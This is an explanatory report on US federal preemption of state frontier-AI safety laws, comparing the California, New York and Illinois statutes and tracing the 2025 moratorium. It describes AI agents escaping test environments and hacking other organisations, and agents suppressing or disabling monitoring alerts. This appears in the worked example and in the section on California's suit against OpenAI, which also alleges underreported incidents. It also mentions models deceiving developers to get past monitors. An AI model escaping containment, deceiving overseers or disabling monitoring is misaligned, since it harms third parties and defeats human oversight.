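# Federal preemption of state AI safety laws and the credibility of US commitments on AI risk

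## What preemption is and how it touches promises made abroad

Federal preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. It has become a leading dispute in US regulation of artificial intelligence (AI). The country has no federal statute on the safety of its most capable AI models, but California, New York and Illinois have passed their own. Since 2025, both Congress and President Trump have tried to displace state AI laws. Meanwhile, the President has begun to make promises about AI to other governments.

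Suppose the US government agrees to a foreign government's request to limit the risk from frontier AI. The foreign government will want to know which American law would stop a company from exceeding the limit. The only American statutes that address the risk are state laws, which the federal government is trying to remove and has not yet replaced. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main federal attempts of the past year as an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement, "none of them a statute".

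### Frontier models, and what a government can ask of their makers

A frontier model is an AI model among the most capable of its time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so lawmakers tend to count the computing operations used in training. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that Utah's HB 286, a bill that failed in 2026, covered developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and put its heaviest duties on those earning at least $500 million a year. The FRONTIER Act, the leading bill in the US House of Representatives, uses the same computing threshold. A company that trains such models is a frontier developer. The threshold is only a proxy for capability, because a more efficient training method could produce an equally dangerous model with fewer operations.

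Catastrophic risk is the severe harm that frontier AI laws address. Legislators usually define it by a number of deaths or injuries, or by a dollar amount of damage.

Public debate often confuses three demands that a government might make of a frontier developer. The mildest is a duty to disclose risk, much as a drug label warns the patient without changing the drug. HB 286 consisted largely of disclosure duties, including publishing a safety plan and reporting to a state office within 15 days of a safety incident.

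A duty to reduce risk goes further by requiring the company to change its product or conduct. Federal car-safety rules, for instance, required manufacturers to fit airbags or other passive restraints, without anyone having to decide how many road deaths were acceptable.

A risk ceiling is an upper limit on the risk from frontier AI that governments agree no developer may exceed. To work, it needs a quantity to limit (say, the yearly chance of an accident that kills a thousand people), an accepted way of estimating that quantity for a given model, and somebody with the power to stop a developer whose estimate is too high. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leadership Now Project, a business leaders' group, asked in November 2026 for government authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models, which is similar to the last of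 these elements.

A company can fully satisfy a disclosure law by publishing an honest account of an alarming risk. If the law instead limited how much risk was allowed, the same account would be grounds for stopping the company. A foreign government that asked for a limit and got a disclosure law would not have what it asked for, but it would still have gained something, because nobody can enforce a limit on a risk that only the developer can see.

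### How federal law displaces state law

Federal preemption comes from the Supremacy Clause in Article VI of the US Constitution. The clause, reproduced in Justia's *Article VI of the U.S. Constitution*, makes the Constitution, federal laws made under it, and treaties "the supreme Law of the Land." State judges must follow them even when state law conflicts with them. Because the clause covers treaties, a promise to a foreign government can itself displace state law in some cases, though many such promises are not treaties.

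Adkins, Pepper and Sykes (2023), in *Federal Preemption*, a primer for members of Congress, set out the ways in which courts find that federal law has displaced state law:

- Express preemption rests on explicit words in a statute or regulation. When Congress deregulated air travel in 1978, it barred states from passing laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier".
- Field preemption rests on an inference: federal regulation of a subject is so thorough, or the federal interest so dominant, that states have no room left, even for rules that agree with the federal ones. Nuclear safety is such a field.
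- Conflict preemption applies where a company cannot obey both laws, or where the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. The Supreme Court's own illustration is a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil, which would defeat a state ban on selling avocados with less than 8%.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. For example, the Supreme Court let California block new nuclear plants until there was somewhere to put the spent fuel, because it accepted that the state's motive was economic and unrelated to radiation. The Court has also sometimes said that it will not read a federal law as displacing the states' traditional powers unless that was Congress's "clear and manifest" purpose. It has applied that presumption inconsistently, and since 2016 several federal appeals courts have dropped it for express preemption. At least two current justices,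 Thomas and Gorsuch, want to abandon preemption based on obstruction of Congress's purposes. If Congress wants to preempt state AI laws, it therefore has good reason to say so in the statute.

Preemption requires a federal law that the state law conflicts with. Executive Order 14365, which President Trump signed in December 2025 to direct federal agencies against state AI laws, does not itself displace any of them. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes the steps that the order's litigation task force would have to go through: the Commerce Department refers a state law, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. Until then, AI companies' obligations under the state law do not change.

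### Ceilings, floors and moratoria

How a court finds preemption is one matter. How much state law goes is another, and the fight over AI is mostly about this.

Floor preemption displaces weaker state laws and lets stricter ones stand. ChangeLab Solutions gives the example of the Clean Water Act, under which states may set pollution limits stricter than the federal standard but not weaker. Ceiling preemption bars states from requiring more than the federal rule does. The Supreme Court found a ceiling in *Geier v. American Honda*, a case about a car with no driver's airbag. Federal regulators had meant to let manufacturers choose among restraints, so an injured driver could not argue that state law required an airbag. The federal statute had a savings clause, which lists the state laws that a preemption provision leaves in force, and the clause covered claims like hers. But as Adkins and colleagues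 explain, the Court held that the clause gave no special protection against implied preemption. The savings clauses in AI bills may likewise protect less than they appear to.

*Asymmetrical Regulation* (Buzbee 2007) argues that floors and ceilings are asymmetrical, because a floor leaves other regulators and courts free to add to the federal rule, whereas a ceiling puts the whole decision in one institution at one time. If that institution is badly informed, slow, or too close to the industry, nobody else can correct its mistakes. Defenders of ceilings answer that a single final rule lets companies plan. The argument over AI follows the same lines. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith 2026) describes a panel in Washington on 1 December 2026. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association asked for one standard that companies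 could follow in all 50 states, while Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, wanted Congress to find the strongest state protections and match them. Buzbee's concern seems weightier for a technology that changes as fast as AI, though it applies less to a federal rule that Congress has to renew every few years.

The word "ceiling" has two meanings here that are easy to confuse. A risk ceiling limits danger, while ceiling preemption limits how strict a state may be. The two can conflict. A state that set its own risk ceiling would violate a federal rule with ceiling preemption, but not one with floor preemption.

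A moratorium is a ban on enacting or enforcing state AI laws for a fixed period. The version that the House passed in 2025 would have covered nearly all state and local AI laws for ten years, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Federal AI Power Grab Could End State Protections for Kids and Workers*. The left-leaning Center for American Progress (2025) distinguishes a moratorium, which pauses state authority and need not set any federal standard, from preemption proper, which replaces state rules with federal ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) thought that the lack of a federal replacement had confused much of the debate. Drafters can also combine the two. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) covers a House draft that joined a federal framework to a three-year bar on state AI laws.

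*Null Preemption* (Nash 2010) uses its title term for cases where the federal government sets a "zero level" of regulation and also keeps the states from filling the gap. Its main example is greenhouse gas from cars under the second Bush administration, when the Environmental Protection Agency held that it could not regulate the emissions and then denied California-style state rules the waiver they needed. Nash accepts that no regulation may sometimes be the right answer, but he argues that a federal government that declines to act should rarely stop a state from judging differently. He allows an exception where federal regulation is unjustified and state rules would impose substantial costs on other states. Supporters of a moratorium on state AI laws would have to argue from that exception, and they have some basis for this, since a developer trains a model once and sells it everywhere.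 Nash is also more suspicious of null preemption by the executive branch than by Congress.

### What Congress may not order

Congress can displace a state's law, but it cannot tell the state's legislature what to enact. The U.S. Supreme Court set out the current form of this anti-commandeering rule in *Murphy v. Nat'l Collegiate Athletic Ass'n* (2018). A 1992 federal statute had barred most states from authorizing sports betting. New Jersey partly repealed its betting ban in 2014, and the sports leagues sued, arguing that forbidding a legislature to act is different from ordering it to act. The Court called that distinction "empty" and struck down the statute, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Supreme Court Bets Against Commandeering* (2018) recounts.

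Under *Murphy*, a federal law must meet two conditions to preempt state law. It must exercise a power that the Constitution lists for Congress, such as the power over interstate commerce, and it must regulate private parties. A law can meet the second condition even if it is worded as a prohibition on states. The Airline Deregulation Act is worded that way, but the Court reads it as giving airlines a federal right to do business subject only to certain federal constraints.

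Commentators disagree about whether Congress could impose a moratorium on state AI laws without setting a federal standard. An article in Just Security calls it "likely unconstitutional" for Congress to decline to regulate and also stop the states from doing so. An essay on the blog of the Yale Journal on Regulation argues that broad preemption without a federal standard would be unwise but within Congress's power. The airline precedent supports the essay's view of that power, since Congress was mostly deregulating there too. It does not quite settle the question, because airlines kept some federal duties and a moratorium alone might leave AI developers with none. The courts never ruled on the 2025 moratorium because the Senate struck it before it could become law. Hung (2026) interprets the Senate's decision as a clear rejection of the idea that nonetheless left the pressure to centralize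 in place.

Under the rule, if the President agrees with other countries on a risk ceiling, Congress can impose it on developers directly but cannot order California to impose it. Congress can still offer states a choice by setting a federal standard that takes effect only where a state has not taken certain steps of its own.

### What another government would look at

A US promise to another government is credible when that government expects the United States to keep it. That depends on whether the federal government has the legal means to make companies comply, and on how easily a later President or Congress could abandon the promise. It also helps if outsiders can tell when the promise has been broken.

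Preemption most directly affects the legal means of keeping a promise made abroad. A moratorium on state laws with no federal rule would leave no enforceable US statute on frontier AI to back the promise. A federal disclosure law with ceiling preemption would create a nationwide duty to report risk, but would stop states from adding limits on the matters it covered. A federal floor would set a national minimum and let stricter state laws stand. In all three cases, a legal cap on risk would exist only if a legislature enacted one.

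Foreign policy is also an argument for displacing state law. In *Crosby v. National Foreign Trade Council* (2000), the Supreme Court set aside a Massachusetts law that restricted state purchases from companies doing business with Burma. The Court reasoned in part that the law weakened the President's capacity to speak for the nation "with one voice". But the state law interfered with sanctions that Congress itself had passed on Burma, and Congress has passed nothing comparable on frontier AI.

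The table below lists the main domestic events so far. Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws* quotes the White House framework in the fifth row, and most of the votes and bill dates come from Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

| Date | Event | Source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| May 2025 | The House passes a budget package with a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws | Heritage Foundation |
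| 1 July 2025 | The Senate votes 99 to 1 to strip the moratorium | Broadband Breakfast |
| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs Executive Order 14365 | Broadband Breakfast |
| 9 January 2026 | The Justice Department announces a task force to challenge state AI laws in court | Mondaq |
| 20 March 2026 | The White House asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens" | Law360 |
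| 4 June 2026 | News breaks of a bipartisan House draft with three years of preemption | Roll Call |
| 1 July 2026 | The Federal Trade Commission votes 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed statement about when federal law preempts state AI laws | Broadband Breakfast |
| 23 July 2026 | Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduce the FRONTIER Act | Broadband Breakfast |
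| 3 November 2026 | Democrats win majorities in both houses of the next Congress | Lau and colleagues |
| 19 November 2026 | Trahan releases an outline that would turn the FRONTIER Act's preemption clause into a floor | Broadband Breakfast |
| 1 December 2026 | Panelists in Washington debate preemption, still with no comprehensive federal AI law | Keith |

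## What the state frontier laws require and what risk they allow

The three state laws on frontier AI have much the same text. Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed the first, SB 53, in September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul of New York signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and in March 2026 she signed an amendment that replaced its text with wording close to California's. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, calls the three together "a de facto national compliance standard" because developers offer their models nationwide.

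The three laws require a developer to write its own safety rules, publish them and follow them, but they don't limit how much risk it may take.

### Whom the laws cover and what counts as catastrophic

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) provides the shared definitions. It applies the usual threshold of 10^26 computing operations to general-purpose models. The count includes both the original training run and later fine-tuning, so a company can cross the threshold by further training a model that started below it. A company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it begins training at this scale, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year.

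Few companies meet these tests today. In *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, Crowell & Moring counts a handful of models above the threshold and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. The firm also interprets the laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in the three states, wherever the company is based.

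Catastrophic risk has the same definition in all three statutes. It is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of the following:

- given expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
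- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition also excludes harm from information that is already public in a similar form and the lawful activity of the federal government, so lawful military use of a frontier model is outside all three laws. The single-incident requirement probably excludes slow, scattered harm as well. A model that stole $1 million from each of 2,000 companies in unrelated incidents would do $2 billion of damage, but no single theft would come near the threshold.

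### What developers must publish and report

A large frontier developer's main duty is to publish a "frontier AI framework", a document describing how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 lists ten topics for the framework, including the thresholds at which the company considers a model's capabilities dangerous, the safeguards it then applies, its use of outside evaluators, and how it guards against theft of unreleased model weights, the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's behavior. The company must review the framework every year. It may change the framework at any time, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

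When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report. A smaller frontier developer's report needs little more than basic product information, such as the release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of the risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. This includes unreleased models, but only those the developer has assessed.

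The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* repeat most of this nearly word for word. The differences are in deadlines, audits, whistleblower protection and penalties.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
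| Who has duties | Developers of models above 10^26 operations, with the heaviest duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Same | Same |
| Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident | Same | Same |
| What developers publish | Safety framework; transparency report with each new model | Same | Same, plus a summary and redacted copy of each audit |
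| Registration with the state | None | Disclosure statement every two years | Disclosure statement every year |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days, to the Office of Emergency Services | Within 72 hours, to an office in the Department of Financial Services | Within 72 hours, to the state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
| Incident with imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours, to an appropriate authority | Same | Same |
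| Compulsory independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None in the Act | Yes |
| Maximum civil penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Enforcer | Attorney General | Attorney General; the new office for registration failures | Attorney General; the emergency agency for registration failures |
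| Legal limit on risk | None | None | None |

In all three states, the main civil penalties apply only to large frontier developers. A smaller frontier developer that failed to report an incident would be breaking the law but would face no fine under it.

Illinois's law is the first in the US to require large frontier developers to undergo yearly independent audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor sees unredacted documents, though the developer may insist on precautions such as review on its own premises. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The industry put up little resistance. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic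 both supported the bill, which passed the Illinois House unanimously and lost only five votes in the Senate.

SB 53 requires a developer only to describe its approach to using third parties. A company that rarely used them could arguably comply by saying so. California's legislature has considered independent auditors in two other bills, SB 813 and AB 1405.

The whistleblower provisions in California and Illinois protect employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. These employees may report to the state attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company poses a "specific and substantial danger" through a catastrophic risk, or has broken the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. California also shifts the burden of proof. Once an employee has shown that whistleblowing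 contributed to an action against them, such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken that action anyway. Employees in other roles who discover the same danger would have to rely on the states' general whistleblower laws.

Much of what the states collect will stay confidential. California, New York and Illinois all exempt incident reports and internal-use assessments from public records requests. California will publish only anonymized totals, beginning in January 2027. New York will start a year later, and Illinois a year after that. California and Illinois officials may pass incident reports to the federal government, but neither statute lists foreign governments as recipients. New York's statute refers more loosely to "other governmental entities". A foreign government seeking information about dangerous incidents at American companies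 would therefore usually depend on the federal government to pass on what the states had told it.

### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

The figures of 50 people and $1 billion only determine which dangers a developer has to write about. SB 53 does not specify how likely harm on that scale may be before the company must stop. Instead, it requires the framework to describe the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to identify dangerous capabilities. The New York and Illinois laws use the same phrase.

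Suppose one developer's framework bars release of a model that can guide a novice through half the steps of making a pathogen, while another's bars release only if the model can guide a novice through every step. Both developers comply with the law. If the first then releases a model that can manage two-thirds of the steps, it has violated its framework and the attorney general can seek a penalty, even though the second could legally release the same model. The first developer could have avoided the penalty by loosening its threshold beforehand and publishing a justification, since no official has to approve the change.

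This gives companies a reason to promise little, since a firm and specific commitment is easier to break than a vague one. New York's law weakens that incentive slightly by requiring the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each topic, while California's requires it to describe how the developer "approaches" them. The bans on materially false or misleading statements also help, because a company cannot legally claim to be applying safeguards it has dropped.

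There is a reasonable case for regulating this way, because developers and regulators have not yet agreed on how to estimate the chance that a given model will cause a catastrophe, and a legislature that set a numerical limit might choose a bad one. Published frameworks at least let outsiders compare companies. California's legislature was also fairly candid about the law's limits. It said its intent was "to create more transparency", and that collective safety would depend partly on developers "taking due care".

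The state laws set no ceiling on risk, and they give no official the power to stop a developer whose model is too dangerous. Illinois's audit comes closest to an accepted way of estimating risk, because an outsider examines the evidence behind a company's claims. But the auditor reports on whether the company "substantially complied" with the statute and on the quality of its internal controls, so a company with very permissive thresholds could pass.

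New York and Illinois forbid large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. The statement contains only names, addresses, major owners and contact details, though the requirement resembles a license. The specific penalty for operating without a statement is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is less than 0.1% of the revenue threshold for a large developer.

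### What New York gave up

The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature first passed in June 2025 came closer to setting a limit on risk. *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, describes it as primarily a transparency bill that would also have barred developers from releasing a model they determined would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm. The firm summarizes critical harm as 100 serious injuries or a billion dollars in damage.

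Hochul signed the bill only after agreeing with legislators to rewrite it. In her signing memo, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reproduces, she referred to "certain clarifications", including published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. But the amendment, which Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* identifies as Senate Bill S8828, repealed and replaced the whole article. Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The new article contains no ban on releasing a model because of the risk it poses.

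The "unreasonable risk" standard that New York dropped was an unusual limit on risk, because it had no numerical threshold and, according to MultiState, left the first judgment to the developer. But courts routinely apply reasonableness standards, and the attorney general could presumably have argued that no sensible company would have released a particular model. Under the amended Act, the attorney general would instead have to show that the company broke its own framework, misled the public, or failed to make a required filing.

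New York's revised AI safety bill cuts the maximum penalties by 90 percent. *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, from the International Association of Privacy Professionals, gives the original maximums as $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. The original bill also required annual safety reviews, while the new text requires an annual review of the framework.

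New York gained some things in return. The amendment lowered the harm threshold from 100 people to more than 50. The original law applied only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The amendment dropped that test, which might have excluded some dangerous models trained by cheaper methods. It also created an office in the Department of Financial Services that can make rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements. That power concerns information, so the office probably could not use it to restore a limit on risk.

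Something similar had already happened in California, where Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, about a year before he signed SB 53. Mondaq's *Charting The Future Of AI Governance* attributes the veto to the bill's broad scope and strict enforcement, including a "kill switch" for systems that went rogue. So the two states where a stricter measure reached the governor's desk both ended up with mainly a disclosure law. These outcomes came from the states' own politics, before any federal law had displaced state rules.

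### When a federal standard can stand in for the state's

SB 53 provides a way to coordinate state and federal incident reporting without preemption. California's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its incident-reporting requirements are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's and it is intended to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk. The federal standard need not require reports to California. Once a developer declares to the office that it will follow a designated federal standard, meeting that standard counts as meeting the state's.

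A developer that has chosen the federal standard and then falls short of it violates SB 53, so California remains the enforcer. Because the designated text can be a guidance document, voluntary federal guidance can become binding under state law for developers that opt in. For example, if a federal agency published voluntary guidance advising developers to report serious incidents within three days, nobody could be fined federally for ignoring it. But if California designated the guidance and a large developer opted in, missing the deadline could cost the company up to $1 million under state law.

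If the federal standard later became weaker than California's, the office would have to withdraw the designation. The provision works rather like floor preemption in reverse, because California defers only to a federal rule at least as strict as its own.

The substitution is also narrower than some descriptions suggest. In California it covers only incident reporting, so the developer must still provide its framework, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. New York's version is similar, except that developers must send the state copies of their federal reports at the same time. Illinois goes much further, letting a federal standard substitute for the entire Act, but only if the standard also requires equivalent independent audits.

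SB 53 gives way to federal authority in two other places. It does not apply to the extent that federal law preempts it, which the Constitution already requires, or where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal entity and a frontier developer. A federal agency could therefore set aside part of SB 53 for a particular company by contract, without Congress acting, although the word "strictly" should keep the exception small.

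### A worked example: escape from a test environment

Suppose a large frontier developer is testing the hacking skills of an unreleased model on computers that are meant to have no internet access. The model gains access anyway and breaks into another company's servers. It copies some data, but nobody is hurt and the damage comes to a few million dollars. The developer learns this at 9 a.m. on Monday, 1 March 2027, when all three laws are in force.

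The duty to report depends on whether this is a "critical safety incident", which the states define identically for this purpose. There are four kinds:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or removes them, and death or bodily injury results. Here nobody has been hurt.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm. A few million dollars is far below $1 billion.
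- The developer loses control of a frontier model and this causes death or bodily injury. The developer has certainly lost control, but again without injury.
- A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit that behavior.

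The developer probably owes an incident report only if the model deceived it, by disguising its traffic or falsifying logs to get past the company's monitors. If the model exploited a software flaw and left plain records of what it did, the developer probably owes none of the three states a report. The company might reply that all this happened inside an evaluation. The better reading seems to be that a test designed to elicit hacking doesn't count as one designed to elicit deception of the developer, but no court has settled the point.

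If the model did deceive its developer, the reports to New York's office and to Illinois's emergency agency and Attorney General are due by 9 a.m. on Thursday, 4 March, and the report to California's Office of Emergency Services is due by 16 March. The New York and Illinois deadlines run from when the developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that a critical incident has occurred. California's runs from when the developer discovers the incident, which leaves more room to argue that discovery came only at the end of a long investigation.

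If the intrusion endangered lives, for instance because the other company ran hospital systems, the developer would also have to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But this duty applies only when the danger comes from a critical safety incident. An undisguised break-in at a hospital might not count as one if it had not yet injured anyone, which is hard to defend as policy. None of the three statutes requires the developer to tell the other company about the intrusion.

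The other duties could still matter when no incident report is due. If the developer's published framework promised isolated testing with constant monitoring and the developer did not provide it, California and New York could each seek penalties for that failure. Illinois could not, because its framework duty starts in 2028. And if the developer assessed the danger from using the model internally, it would send the states a summary at the next scheduled interval, perhaps three months later.

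### California's suit against OpenAI

An incident similar to this example happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force. On 16 November, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court.

According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint describes about 700 autonomous agents (AI models using software tools with little human direction) attacking Hugging Face over roughly two and a half days. It alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but publicly disclosed only 27. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these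 are incidents OpenAI itself reported, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI models obtained non-public data from Australian government websites in June 2026, so at least one foreign government may have a direct interest in what American law requires of the company.

Bonta's office said the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to test models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). In the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the company's published technical reports and stronger safeguards, and said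 it would keep working with Bonta's office. No court has ruled on the allegations.

In the suit, the state alleges that OpenAI violated California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, by misleading the public about the safety of its testing and letting its agents enter other organizations' systems without authorization. Its other claim is public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that interferes with rights shared by a community or a considerable number of people.

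Bonta wants court orders to stop the alleged practices, along with restitution, the surrender of any profits from them, and a civil penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), a win for the state would likely force OpenAI to adopt monitoring systems and secure testing environments. The money looks secondary to those changes. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. A court might well count violations differently, for example by the number of misleading statements or the number of people misled.

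Press accounts of California's complaint describe only the two claims above and do not mention SB 53, the state's frontier AI law. The complaint may still cite SB 53, because a breach of another statute can be the "unlawful" practice in an unfair competition claim. No action to collect penalties under SB 53 itself appears to have become public by early December 2026.

The text of SB 53 suggests some reasons for choosing the older laws. The Hugging Face attack caused no reported deaths, injuries or damage near $1 billion, so it would count as a critical safety incident only if OpenAI's models had deceived the company in the way the fourth definition requires. Another episode in the complaint may fit that definition better. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported in October that agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If they did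 so by deception and in a way that showed increased catastrophic risk, OpenAI would have had to report the episode to California within 15 days. Because such reports are confidential, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it did.

The remedies also differ. SB 53 authorizes civil penalties against the company, but its only injunctions protect whistleblowers, so a judge cannot use it to order changes in how the company tests its models. Unfair competition and nuisance law do let a judge order changes. Bonta could perhaps seek SB 53 penalties as well if he found that OpenAI had broken its own published framework, since the statute leaves other legal remedies in place and does not require him to choose between them.

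The nuisance claim raises the question of how much risk is too much, which the frontier statutes leave open. According to IBTimes UK, California argues that unsafe testing has too little value to society to justify the danger it creates for companies, public bodies and people online. To rule for the state on that theory, a judge would have to decide that a particular level of risk was too high. The ruling would set a limit of a kind, but it would come after the harm and bind only OpenAI. Other developers would have to guess how it applied to their own tests.

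States without frontier laws have also acted on the Hugging Face attack. The Alabama Attorney General's Office announced a subpoena in August in *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026), and 15 states jointly demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* (2026). If a federal law displaced only the three frontier statutes, attorneys general could still bring cases like Bonta's. If it also displaced general consumer protection and nuisance law, they would lose the only tools that a state has so far publicly used in court over the attack.

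## The 2025 moratorium and why the Senate removed it

Congress first tried to displace state AI laws in May 2025, before any governor had signed a frontier law. The proposal was part of H.R. 1, the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, which also contained President Trump's tax cuts and spending plans. The House Energy and Commerce Committee released its part of the text on 11 May, according to Tech Policy Press. Under Section 43201, for ten years no state or locality could "enforce any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems. According to the *Guide to Congress’ proposed 10-year moratorium on state AI laws*, the section also gave the Commerce Department $500 million to modernize federal computer systems, but the ban applied to every state regardless of that money.

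The House passed the bill early on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214, with one member voting present. The House Republican Cloakroom's *Summary of Business for Legislative Day of May 21, 2025* (2025) lists the vote under 21 May because that legislative day ran past midnight. The Congressional Record's *Providing for Consideration of H.R. 1, One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (2025) shows that the House only began debating the rule for the bill at 11:50 p.m., so the vote came after midnight. Accounts that date it to July probably confuse it with the House's second vote, on 3 July, after the Senate had removed the moratorium.

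### From a ban to a condition on money

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, and ending debate on an ordinary bill takes 60 votes. H.R. 1 was a reconciliation bill, a type of budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Reconciliation bills are subject to the Byrd rule, which, as the Center for American Progress explains, bars provisions that do not affect the budget or whose effect on it is merely incidental to their policy purpose. Forbidding California to enforce a law costs the federal government nothing, so the House's version was unlikely to survive in the Senate.

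Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore wrote the ban into the statute behind the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program (BEAD), which gives states money to build internet connections. The Center for American Progress interpreted his first draft as still binding every state and using the grants only to enforce the ban. In Fierce Network's *The Senate’s reconciliation bill could throw a wrench into BEAD disbursements*, policy analyst Blair Levin said the ban might fail the Byrd rule even with $500 million of new BEAD money attached.

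In his next draft, Cruz called the moratorium a "temporary pause". Axios (2025) reported on 23 June that the Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the chamber's rules, had approved the draft. The parliamentarian then advised another rewrite, according to the Center for American Progress, and the committee released new text on 25 June. Under that text, a state would have had to pause its AI laws only if it accepted part of the new $500 million.

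| Version | Length | Which states it bound | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| House bill, May 2025 | Ten years | All | The House passed it |
| First Senate draft, June 2025 | Ten years | All, as the Center for American Progress read it | Cruz rewrote it |
| Senate text of 25 June 2025 | Ten years | Those accepting new BEAD money | The Senate struck it |
| Blackburn-Cruz amendment, 30 June 2025 | Five years | Those accepting new BEAD money | Cruz withdrew it |

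Because of the Byrd rule, the moratorium had changed from a ban into a condition on funding that states could refuse. This was awkward for supporters who wanted one rule for the whole country. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the bill would create "a single national standard for AI", but it could do so only if every state took the money.

### Whether all BEAD funds were at risk

The new $500 million was small compared with the $42.45 billion in BEAD funds that the Commerce Department had already legally committed to the states. None of that money had yet been spent on building networks, so people disputed whether the federal government could take it back from a state that enforced an AI law.

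Cruz's office told Axios that only the new money was affected. In a statement quoted by longform.social, his committee called the pause "voluntary and not a federal mandate on states".

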